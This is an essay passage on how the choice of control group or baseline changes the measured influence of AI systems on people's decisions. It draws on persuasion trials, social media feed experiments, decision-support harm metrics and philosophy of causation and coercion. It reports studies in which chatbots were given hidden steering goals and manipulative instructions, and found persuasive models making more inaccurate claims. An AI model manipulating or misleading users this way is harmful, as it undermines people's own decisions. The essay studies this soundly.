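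This is another case of overdetermination. The first developer alone would create a 72% chance of catastrophe, the second adds 14.4 percentage points and the third 2.88. Averaging over all the orders in which they might enter gives each a Shapley share of 29.76 points, exactly a third of the total, as the author had estimated. The author accepted the correction and added a footnote, also noting there that the risks are correlated because developers use similar technology.

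The commenter agreed that the calculation leaves out coordination. One developer who stops removes 2.88 points, and three who stop together remove all 89.28.

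## How the control group changes the measured effect

A control group is a baseline that researchers can observe. In a randomised trial, its decisions estimate the second term in the influence formula, P(*D* | do(*b*)), where *b* is whatever the researchers gave that group.

Suppose a researcher gives the pushy answer to 1,000 people like Maya and the balanced answer to another 1,000. In the first group 650 choose surgery, and in the second 500 do. The measured influence is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of about 11 to 19. The interval accounts for chance but not for the choice of control group. If the second group had asked a typical assistant instead, about 600 would have chosen surgery, making the measured influence 5 points, with an interval of about 1 to 9.

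A control that resembles the treatment also makes an effect easier to miss. With 300 people in each group instead of 1,000, the interval around those 5 points would include zero, and a company could truthfully report that it found no significant influence. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that anyone who asks that question should always add "Compared to what?"

### Social media feeds

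Twitter began ranking its users' home timelines by algorithm in 2016, but kept a random group of accounts on the old timeline, which showed the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2022) used this control group of nearly two million daily active accounts to measure how much ranking increased the reach of politicians' tweets. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking increased the reach of the mainstream right more than that of the mainstream left.

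Comparison with this control shows what the algorithm's ranking added, given the accounts people already followed. A newest-first timeline favours whoever posts most often, so it isn't neutral. The study measured reach, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 US election, while a control group kept the ranked feed. Each platform had more than 20,000 participants. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

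Critics objected that the control group's feed changed during the experiment. After the election, Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?*, showed that these changes reduced the misinformation that the control group saw. The experiment therefore partly compared the newest-first feed with emergency ranking, which may have shown people less misinformation than Facebook's usual ranking. This weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the one about attitudes.

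Economists have used a more drastic comparison by paying people to deactivate their social media accounts. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) studied people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated knew less about the news, were less polarised and reported greater well-being than people who kept their accounts. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar six-week experiment in 2020 with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The effects on polarisation were close to zero, with narrow confidence intervals, but people who deactivated took part in politics less, mainly online.

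Deactivation experiments measure a platform's effect on one person while her friends stay on it. The chronological-feed experiment measures the effect of ranking on people who keep using the platform. If people's outcomes don't differ between two feeds, both feeds may still have changed them by the same amount, since both show posts from the same friends and pages. None of these experiments used a feed of random posts, which the simulated-recommender studies used as their no-influence baseline.

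### One chatbot, several controls

Researchers who study chatbots have more freedom, because they can write the alternative themselves. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 0–100 scale before and after a conversation with a language model that argued for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking to it.

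Other groups talked to a different version of the model or to one given different instructions. The table lists the comparisons, with intervals for the two averaged over all the experiments.

| One group | The other group | Difference in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to GPT-4.5 | Had no persuasive conversation | 10.5 points |
| Talked to GPT-4.5 | Read a message by GPT-4.5 | 3.6 points |
| Talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o | Had no persuasive conversation | 11.8 points |
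| Talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o | Talked to the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| Talked to a model told to use facts and evidence | Talked to a model told only to be persuasive | 2.3 points (1.8 to 2.8) |
| Talked to a model that had information about them | Talked to a model without it | 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6) |

The first two rows describe the same conversations with GPT-4.5. A campaign that currently does nothing could expect them to move people by about 10.5 points. A campaign that already sends out written messages as good as GPT-4.5's could expect to gain only 3.6 points more than the messages achieve, because reading the message moves people by about 6.9 points. The fourth row uses the previous version of a product as the baseline, which hides most of the newer model's influence.

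The last row shows that personal data added only 0.4 points to the effect of a model that could already move people by several points without knowing anything about them. Readers worried that AI will use personal data to manipulate voters could easily misread this as evidence that the model's total influence is small, which the comparison didn't measure.

None of these controls was a balanced account of the issue, so the experiments can't show how far people's views ended up from where good information would have put them. This matters because the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive combinations moved people by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of their claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, compared with 16% on average.

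### Human persuaders as the control

If a campaign replaces its staff with a chatbot, the relevant comparison is what the staff would have achieved. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions, then chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, without being told which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. This control accounts for any effect of chatting for a few minutes and of answering the same question twice.

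| Human persuaders | Their effect, relative to the unrelated chat | How much further the AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 points (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 points (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |

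In every row, the two effects add up to about 13 points, which is the AI's influence relative to the unrelated chat. So the same AI's influence is about 13, 8 or 5 points, depending on whether the alternative is a chat about something else, an ordinary person or a champion debater. The result also depends on the statistical analysis, since the gap between the AI and the debaters was 6.0 points instead of 4.6 when the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI conversations in their own experiment.

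Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, some participants talked to an AI that was restricted to the debaters' length and speed. The unrestricted AI moved people 4.2 points further than the restricted one (2.8 to 5.5). The restricted AI did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

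The slow AI is a useful control because it isolates the effect of how much an AI can write in the time available. The comparison suggests that this explains the AI's advantage over debaters. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slow one made about 12. But a company that used the slow AI as its baseline would report an influence of 4 points, although the slow AI moved people by nearly 10 points.

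The human persuaders in these trials were strangers typing into a chat window with copying and pasting disabled, whereas Maya's physiotherapist has known her for years. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people who already have a relationship with the recipient can be unusually effective, and that salespeople or politicians might do better than the persuaders they tested. The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, but they may have been less practised at typing their arguments than at speaking them.

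In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI, to a canvasser, or to a chatbot about an unrelated topic, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6).

The paper therefore describes the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio compares only the money given beyond what people would have given anyway. If the control group gave 40 pence on average, the charity would receive about a third more from each person who talked to the AI (61.3 pence) than from each person who talked to a canvasser (46.6 pence). Both descriptions would be correct, but a fundraiser choosing between the AI and canvassers would need the comparison of total donations.

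### Controls that inform or persuade

The control group in Google DeepMind's manipulation study did not use AI, but it did read material that favoured one side. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) covers nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read flip cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For half of these people, the model was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

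The researchers measured whether people strengthened or reversed their opinions in the intended direction, and whether they then acted on them, such as by agreeing to sign a petition. On policy, both versions of the chatbot changed more opinions than the cards did. On health, the chatbot without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's opinions.

The chatbot may still have changed people's opinions. Suppose that 30% of people would strengthen their opinion of a supplement without reading anything, 45% after talking to the chatbot and 50% after reading the cards. The chatbot's effect is then -5 percentage points compared with the cards and +15 points compared with no material. The study had no group that received no material, so its results can't distinguish this case from one in which the chatbot had no effect or even weakened opinions.

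The comparison between the two chatbots also shows how a control can hide influence. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative chatbot's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the ordinary chatbot's. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two in how many people changed their opinions or agreed to act, even though the manipulative chatbot clearly influenced people when the cards were the control. The ordinary chatbot also had a hidden goal, which made any effect of the instruction to manipulate harder to detect, and Maya would have reason to object to either chatbot.

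Trials of political knowledge often find no difference between a chatbot and the control because the control is another good source. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes trials with 2,858 participants in which people researched political topics with either a chatbot or internet search. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost the same amount with both tools. This was true of all four topics, even when the researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive.

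In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey compared ChatGPT with no help and with Google in two nationally representative US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google. Depending on the control group, a newspaper could report that ChatGPT teaches people about vaccines or that it makes no difference. The Google comparison suggests that people who replace search with a chatbot won't know less about politics, at least on topics like these, but it doesn't show that chatbots leave people's beliefs unchanged.

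Equal gains in knowledge can also lead to different decisions. A chatbot could teach people as many true facts as a search engine while choosing facts that favour one party, much as the prosecutor chose an honest test that favoured conviction. A knowledge test wouldn't detect this, so a researcher interested in how people vote has to measure that directly.

A closer match between treatment and control makes it easier to say what caused a difference. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide, for the California referendums of November 2024. They randomly assigned voters to use either BallotBot or a traditional digital guide. BallotBot users got better at answering in-depth questions and became less overconfident. Because both groups used the same kind of material, the difference mostly reflects what a chat adds to it. But if BallotBot had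 repeated a slant in the guide, the comparison would not have shown it.

### An average of zero

All these trials compare groups, and opposite changes within a group can cancel out, as with Maya's knee. In Lehner and Yeo's invented clinic, the AI helps clinicians find 25 cancers and makes them miss 10. Among the 800 healthy patients, it causes 70 false alarms and prevents 90. The AI therefore changes 195 of 1,000 diagnoses. But clinicians diagnose cancer in 325 patients without the AI and in 320 with it, so the influence formula gives half a percentage point.

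The number of correct diagnoses, which rises from 765 to 800, is more informative but still combines gains and losses. The AI helped find cancer in 25 patients, but that does not benefit another patient whose cancer the clinician missed because of the AI.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies this problem with a tool that narrows a person's options. People had to identify the object in a blurred or distorted picture from 16 possible labels. An image classifier picked out the most plausible labels, called a prediction set, and the person had to choose one of them. Having fewer options can make people more accurate on average. But if the set leaves out the correct label, a person who would have chosen it without the tool has to get the answer wrong.

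They count a case as harmed if the person would have been right alone and is wrong with the tool. As with Maya's own decision, nobody can observe both outcomes, so they assume that someone who finds the correct label among many options would also find it among fewer, as long as it is still there. The harm in a single case is then

$$h = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the person is right alone and the set omits the correct label}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

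Researchers can calculate this harm from records of people working alone. Every setting of the tool that removed some options harmed some cases, including settings that raised average accuracy. The most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harmed cases. The same trade-off between accuracy and harm appeared in 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had used the tool.

In an invented example, a person working alone labels 770 of 1,000 pictures correctly. The tool leaves out the correct label on 30 pictures, 15 of which she would have got right alone. On the other 970, it raises her score from 755 to 875. Her total rises to 875, a gain of 10.5 percentage points, and the tool harms 15 cases, or 1.5%.

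No experiment can test the assumption behind the 1.5%. Straitouri and colleagues also use a weaker assumption that an experiment can check, which is that people do at least as well *on average* with fewer options, if the correct one is among them. Under this assumption, the tool might also have confused her on some pictures that she would have got right alone. Using only the records of her working alone, the harm could be from 1.5% to 23%. The upper end counts 215 more errors as harm, because she got 215 pictures wrong alone when the set included the correct label, and she could make at most that many errors on such pictures with the tool. The paper reports that the range is often wide in practice.

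A hospital can make this estimate before anyone uses the tool. This is an advantage over the definition in Richens and colleagues, which starts from what happened with the AI in place. But the estimate assumes that people working alone will work the same way after the tool arrives. That may not hold, since the clinicians missed more treatments when the AI deferred.

Averages can also hide opposite changes in persuasion trials, and researchers usually check for this by looking at subgroups. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 49 subgroups, by age, politics and so on, and found a significant AI advantage in 45 of them. This makes it unlikely that the AI persuaded one large group while moving another in the opposite direction. Opposite changes could still occur within a subgroup, because each subgroup's result is also an average.

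Another option is to count only the people who move in the intended direction, as Akbulut and colleagues did. This prevents opposite changes from cancelling out, but it leaves out people who moved the other way. Suppose a chatbot persuades 20% of people to switch to its side and makes another 20% switch to the opposite side, while a leaflet persuades 10% and pushes nobody the other way. By this count, the chatbot looks twice as influential as the leaflet, but its average effect is zero. Counting backfiring separately, as in the experiments with pairs of AI models, would show the changes in both directions.

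### Spillovers

A standard trial assumes that the treatment doesn't reach the control group. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) describes an experiment in which an assistant suggested rewordings to people who were discussing a divisive political topic online. They could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. A partner in such a conversation reads the reworded messages even if she has no assistant herself. The paper raises the possibility of cascading effects on political life beyond these conversations.

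Spillovers can make a trial underestimate an AI's total effect. Suppose 40% of a clinic's 1,000 patients would choose surgery if nobody had an AI assistant. Half of the patients get the assistant, and 65% of them choose surgery. They talk to the other patients, and 48% of those patients choose surgery. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 17 percentage points, or 85 extra operations among the 500 users. Compared with a clinic where nobody had the assistant, there are 165 extra operations, 125 among the users and 40 among the others.

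Researchers can reduce the problem by randomly assigning whole clinics instead of individual patients, but this requires many clinics and doesn't help if the influence travels through the web or national news. Twitter's control group had a similar weakness, because its members saw posts by people who used the ranked timeline and could tailor their posts to it.

In a deactivation experiment, a person who leaves Facebook for six weeks still hears from friends who read the news there, and her friends still expect to find her on it. Allcott and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of one person leaving but not the effect of Facebook's existence, which might be larger or smaller.

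### Effects after several months

Most trials measure opinions immediately after the conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained one month later. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 participants who had discussed policies rated those policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

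These effects come from one or a few conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers should test whether repeated conversations maintain or increase them. Fading also matters less when people act quickly. If Maya has her operation two weeks after the pushy answer, it won't help her that the answer's effect on her opinion would have disappeared by winter.

By the ten-month follow-up, members of the control group may also have discussed the same policies with chatbots at home. If so, the follow-up measures the effect of one extra persuasive conversation, and the control group is closer to the typical-system baseline than to a world without AI.

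### When everyone already uses AI

The problem gets worse as more people use chatbots. Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think* reports that it would now be hard to find a comparison group never exposed to them, and that it is too soon to measure long-term effects. A researcher it quotes, who studies how people hand mental work over to tools, says it would be "unethical" to deny people a technology in a long-term randomised trial.

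Researchers can still take a chatbot away from volunteers for a month. But someone who loses an assistant after relying on it for three years isn't in the same position as someone who never had one. She may have stopped phoning her physiotherapist or forgotten which websites she used to trust. The trial would measure the effect of losing the assistant, which could be much larger than the effect of gaining it.

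Another open question, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, is what AI conversations replace. They note that ordinary political advocacy is often selective or misleading too. Suppose one in five people who talk to a campaign's chatbot would otherwise have talked to a canvasser, and the rest to nobody. By the trial's figures, the canvassers would have moved the group by an average of 1.4 points, so the chatbot's influence is about 11.5 points instead of 12.9. If only one in fifty people the campaign contacts talks to the chatbot, and those people respond like the paid participants, the average effect on everyone contacted is about a quarter of a point.

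These trials also had only one side using AI in each conversation. If two rival campaigns had equally persuasive chatbots and every voter talked to both, with equal and opposite effects, voters' average opinion would stay where it would have been without any AI. If one campaign then switched its chatbot off, average opinion would move about 13 points towards the other campaign, assuming the trial's figure still held. Each chatbot therefore has a large influence compared with its own absence, even though the two together have no influence on the average compared with a world without AI. Hackenburg and colleagues add that in such a contest, the companies that build the models could affect the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

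## Whether any baseline is the correct one

Measured against different control groups, the same AI can have an influence of 13 points or of 5. Anyone who wants a single figure for the AI's influence will then ask which comparison is the proper one. One argument concludes that causal facts alone can't answer this:

1. Influence is a difference between two cases.
2. Every option open to an AI that someone has consulted, including silence, affects her decision.
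3. No causal fact singles out one of those options as the zero point.
4. So counting a decision as the AI's effect rests on a norm (a view of what the AI ought to have done) or on a purpose (what somebody wants to find out).

Most of this holds up, but the claim about every option is too strong, and the conclusion is weaker than it looks.

### Whether influence is always a difference

The influence formula makes the first premise true by definition. But people also call something a cause when the outcome would have happened without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* borrows a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. Without the heart attack he would have died anyway, yet the heart attack killed him. Such cases are one reason that forty years of debate have cast doubt on every simple analysis of causation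 in terms of what would otherwise have happened, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

Maya could be in Batman's position. Suppose the assistant persuades her on Monday to book the operation, and on Tuesday a clinic's leaflet arrives that would have persuaded her if she hadn't already booked. Without the assistant's answer, she would still have booked the same operation.

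In their analysis, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern handle the Batman example with a definition of causation that Halpern developed. To apply it, we consider what would have happened if the suspected cause had been different while certain other facts stayed as they were. If we hold fixed the fact that the leaflet persuaded nobody and remove Monday's answer, Maya doesn't book, so the answer caused the booking.

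This repair keeps the comparison but adds a second choice, about which facts to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues object that the definition allows too many of them. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, then had the officer attempted a rescue, the second wouldn't have fired either and the soldier would have lived. By the definition, the officer therefore harmed him by staying, although no attempt could have saved him.

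Richens and colleagues prefer to choose which causal paths to count based on the question being asked. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that this gives modelers too much freedom to get the results they want. Both sides seem to have a fair point, and both judge an act by comparing it with an alternative.

Another way to avoid choosing a baseline is to look for a physical process that links cause and effect, as in theories that base causation on conservation laws. Such a theory could confirm that light from the screen carried the answer to Maya's eyes. But the light also carried the logo at the top of the page, so the process doesn't show which part affected her decision. Under such a theory, a withheld warning could never be a full cause of what she did, because silence carries nothing.

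### Whether every option affects the decision

"Affects" needs a comparison too. The options in Maya's table certainly differ from one another, since 45% of people choose surgery after silence and 30% after a refusal. But suppose the premise means that every option moves people away from what they would do without the assistant, which is 40%. Then an assistant can get around it by staying silent two-thirds of the time and refusing one-third of the time:

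$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 45\% + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 30\% = 40\%$$

This policy leaves the average unchanged compared with a world without the assistant, but it still changes individual people by reassuring some and frightening others.

The premise also fails for people who have already made the decision. The engineer who signed the server order on Monday will have bought the servers whatever the agent tells her on Tuesday. The agent's influence on that purchase is zero whichever of its possible replies is used as the baseline.

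A safer version of the claim is that when an AI's replies could change someone's decision, no reply is certain to leave that decision as it would have been without the AI. This is enough for the rest of the argument. It is also an empirical claim, so it could matter little for questions on which people ignore refusals or silence.

### Whether causal facts supply a zero point

The case for the third premise begins with the fact that, for each possible reply, there is a true figure for how many people like Maya would choose surgery after it. These figures determine the difference in effect between any two replies, but they don't determine which figure is the no-influence baseline.

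The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer goes further and treats causation itself as comparative. He describes it as a relation between four things, in a formulation that Weber and De Bal quote from his 2005 paper: "c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also lists two simpler views, one that adds an alternative only to the cause and one only to the effect.

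For Maya, it also matters which alternative outcome we compare her surgery with. Suppose the typical assistant would also have led her to surgery, but a year later. Then getting the pushy answer rather than the typical one caused her to have surgery this spring rather than next spring, but it did not cause her to have surgery rather than physiotherapy. The question "Did the answer cause her operation?" is therefore incomplete. Once it names both the alternative answer and the alternative outcome, the correct reply doesn't depend on anybody's values.

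Weber and De Bal assess the idea in law, genetics and physics and find it useful in all three, for different reasons. Schaffer argues that courts in liability cases already compare what happened with a specific alternative in which the person suing would have been better off.

Other philosophers reply that some causal claims are correct whatever alternative people have in mind. The pushy answer raised the surgery rate relative to silence, a refusal, a balanced answer, a typical assistant and no assistant, so "the answer pushed people towards surgery" seems true even if no baseline is named. But relative to a surgeon, the answer lowered the rate by 5 points.

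Better evidence for the premise comes from pairs of stories with the same causal structure. In one of Richens and colleagues' pairs, Bob has two dollars, and a thief called Alice steals one of them, which stops a more skilful thief from stealing both. In the other story, a captor is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach Bob, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The same equations describe both stories, because in each Alice does something bad to Bob that prevents something worse. Yet many people think she harmed him only in the first. Richens and colleagues get both verdicts by ignoring Alice's effect on the other thief in the first story and including her effect on the captor in the second.

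A defender of causal facts could reply that the equations leave out Alice's reasons. She shot Bob to spare him, but she robbed him for the money. That difference is real and may explain the verdicts about human beings. It helps less with an AI system, whose intentions are in dispute, and it doesn't determine how much of Maya's decision came from the AI's answer.

### Defaults and doing nothing

*Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock 2007) is the most developed attempt to base a zero point on facts. Hitchcock divides the possible states of a thing into default and deviant ones. A default state is what we would expect if we knew of no intervening cause, typically because the state sustains itself. For example, an object in Newtonian physics keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it. One of his rules of thumb is that we tend to regard a person's keeping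 still as the default and her voluntary movements as deviant.

In Hitchcock's main example, an assassin poisons someone's coffee, and a bodyguard who has the antidote doesn't use it. The victim would have lived if either had acted differently. But the poisoning explains the death by itself, whereas withholding an antidote is fatal only if there is already poison. Hitchcock calls the death's dependence on the bodyguard "parasitic" and takes no position on whether it is genuine causation.

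Maya's assistant resembles the bodyguard when it fails to mention the heart condition that makes her operation risky. Its silence matters only because of that condition. On this view, silence does look like a natural no-influence baseline, and an untrue answer looks like a departure from it.

But Hitchcock's own criterion supports the opposite conclusion when someone has consulted the assistant. Once Maya has typed a question, we expect a reply in the absence of interference, and she would take a blank screen as a sign that something had failed. An unprompted notification is different because she expected silence. If the default is the usual reply, though, the baseline is again the assistant's own average answer, and an assistant that always pushes surgery counts as having no influence.

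Defaults also depend on the theory one applies. Hitchcock notes that common sense treats being alive as the default for a person, while a physiologist, who sees how much work the body does to stay alive, might treat death as the default. He wants only the pattern of what depends on what to be objective. He thinks judgements about which event was *the* cause help us evaluate responsibility afterwards, and that we can let practical considerations affect them.

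He later developed the idea with Halpern in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), which ranks possible situations by how normal they are. Two people can then agree on every dependency in a case but disagree about its causes because they rank situations differently. A developer who regards refusals as normal and a patient who regards them as strange disagree in this way.

A case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests that doing nothing isn't special just because it takes no effort. A man is in a sealed room full of fine metallic dust. If he keeps perfectly still for two minutes, the dust will settle and close an electric circuit. Keeping still here seems to bring about the result, because almost any movement would prevent it. Bennett's test is how many of the available ways of behaving would have led to the result. For Maya's assistant, that would mean counting its possible replies.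 Most replies to a question about surgery that draw on her medical records would presumably mention her heart, so on this test an assistant that leaves it out is more like the man who keeps still than like a bystander.

Alastair Norcross argues in "Harming in Context" (2005) that the context of a conversation determines which alternative we compare an act with, so there is no fact about whether the act was harmful apart from any comparison. He accepts that people can still call acts harmful, much as they can call a building tall without a universal standard of height.

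Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* describes a different objection from law, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's claim that the distinction between causes and mere conditions is often one of fact, not of legal policy. A fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped match, but we normally call only the match the cause. Hart and Honoré seem right that courts build on a distinction people already make. But that distinction depends on what is ordinary in a place, and in a laboratory that normally excludes oxygen, a leak of oxygen would be the cause. A court judging an AI would similarly have to decide whether "ordinary" means what people did before assistants or what assistants usually do.

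### Expected and morally required courses

The argument's last step has a gap. Someone could accept all the premises about causation and still say that the correct baseline is what usually happens, which is a fact rather than a norm or a purpose.

Robert Nozick faced this problem in his 1969 essay "Coercion", where a threat makes somebody worse off than a baseline and an offer makes her better off. In one of his cases, an owner beats his slave every day and then proposes not to beat him tomorrow if the slave does something for him. This is an offer relative to what normally happens, but a threat relative to what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery.

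In another case, a drug supplier normally sells an addict a dose for $20, and now demands a disagreeable task as well. The demand is a threat relative to what normally happens, but an offer relative to what morality requires, because Nozick supposes that morality requires the supplier not to supply the drug at all.

Nozick calls the proposals to the slave and the addict threats. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* objects that he switches baselines, using the moral course for the slave and the normal course for the addict. But Nozick has a rule for this. When the two courses differ, he uses the one the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, and the addict would prefer his usual supply.

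The rule works fairly well in Maya's case. If assistants don't usually mention heart risks but ought to, and she would rather hear about them, the baseline is a warning. The rule works less well if the assistant has shaped her preferences. If it first convinced her that warnings only cause worry, the baseline would be no warning.

According to the course notes *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected the normal course of events as a baseline because he considered it unstable. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they expected, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which takes away the proposer's own contribution. For an AI assistant, this is the world without the assistant. This baseline handles the merchant well, but it gives little guidance about someone who ought to have contributed more.

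Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) develops the moral side. In one of his cases, a man is drowning, and a passer-by in a boat offers to save him for $10,000. Whether this is a threat to let him drown or a harsh offer depends on whether the passer-by has a duty to rescue him. The man is equally desperate either way, so the pressure he feels doesn't determine which it is. Wertheimer found that courts reason similarly, by asking what rights people had before the proposal.

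The usual course of events can serve as a baseline, and someone who chooses it can find out what it is by observation alone. Choosing it over the morally required course needs a reason, but the reason need not be moral. For example, a company may want to predict what will change if it withdraws its assistant. Comparing the assistant with last year's version would then be a mistake, because that comparison doesn't show what would happen without the assistant. A baseline can therefore be incorrect for a particular question, although none is correct for every question.

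### What the assistant owed Maya

A moralised baseline compares what happened with what would have happened if the person had received what somebody owed her. Suppose again that Maya has the dangerous heart condition, and that 45% of such patients have the operation without a warning and 15% have it after one. The assistant doesn't mention her heart. Under this baseline, how much its silence influenced her depends on whether it had a duty to warn her.

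| Situation | What the assistant owed her | Baseline share choosing surgery | Influence of not mentioning her heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asked a shopping assistant about knee braces | Nothing about her heart | 45% | 0 points |
| The hospital's assistant checks records before operations | A warning | 15% | 30 points |
| The same, but she has asked not to hear about risks | Respect for her request | 45% | 0 points |
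| The hospital's assistant must also book a heart specialist | A warning and an appointment | 5% | 40 points |

Only the duty differs across the four situations. In each, her heart is the same, the assistant does the same thing and 45% of patients like her go ahead. In the hospital's case, the assistant has influenced her by 30 points without mentioning her heart, and the size of that influence doesn't depend on whether she inferred anything from the silence.

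This baseline matches how people assign responsibility better than the others do, since nobody would blame the shopping assistant. But people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much influence there was, because they disagree about the duty. A hospital could report zero influence by arguing that it had promised only that its assistant would check for allergies. Developers would have an incentive to promise less, and a line such as "this is not medical advice" might lower the measured influence without changing any patient's decision.

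The baseline also does not measure influence that meets every duty. If the hospital's assistant gives the warning, its measured influence is zero, even though the warning led 30 patients in 100 not to have surgery. That would be a strange figure to publish in a study of how AI affects medical decisions, but it makes more sense in an inquiry into whether the hospital failed someone.

### Definitions of harm

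The two formal definitions of harm also require choosing a baseline. Richens and colleagues say that no default action suits every case. A bystander with no duty of care who doesn't treat a dying patient fails to benefit him but doesn't harm him, because the default for a bystander is not to treat. A doctor whose guidelines require treatment harms the patient by not treating him.

For Maya's group, suppose that one in five patients with the heart condition dies in the operation and the others survive. Without a warning, 45 of 100 patients have the operation and nine die. With a warning, 15 have it and three die. If the default is to warn, silence causes at least six deaths per 100 patients, and as many as nine if the three who would die after a warning are different people from the nine who would die without one. If the default is silence, silence causes no harm, by definition. *The Limits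 of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that, for a given default, outsiders can work out similar limits on the harm an AI *expects* from its decisions by watching what it does.

Inaction can be harmful in this framework. Richens and colleagues describe an investor, also called Alice, whose AI assistant manages an $80 stake with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Their default is to leave the investment alone. Relative to that, cancelling it and giving her the $80 back has an expected harm of about $51, from the cases in which the investment would have returned more than $80. If the default were instead to cancel, leaving the money invested would have an expected harm of about $31, from the cases in which it returns less than $80.

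Beckers, Chockler and Halpern prefer a default *utility*, a level of well-being that the person could expect. An action harms her if she ends up below that level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. For strict harm, they also require that the alternative would not have led to a worse outcome. They criticise default actions using the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible allergy. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero, even though the drug clearly harmed the patient.

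Richens and colleagues can avoid this criticism here by choosing "no treatment" as the default, as they do in a similar example, because the question is about what the treatment itself did. But the criticism applies to any developer that adopts its own published rules as the default action, since an assistant that follows the rules would then never count as harming anyone.

A default level of well-being also needs a basis. In one example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, and in another he decides not to tip a waiter. The two cases have the same causal structure and can have the same payoffs. Batman didn't harm Robin, who had no reason to expect the clubs, but he did harm the American waiter, who relies on tips. He wouldn't have harmed the waiter in a country where nobody expects a tip.

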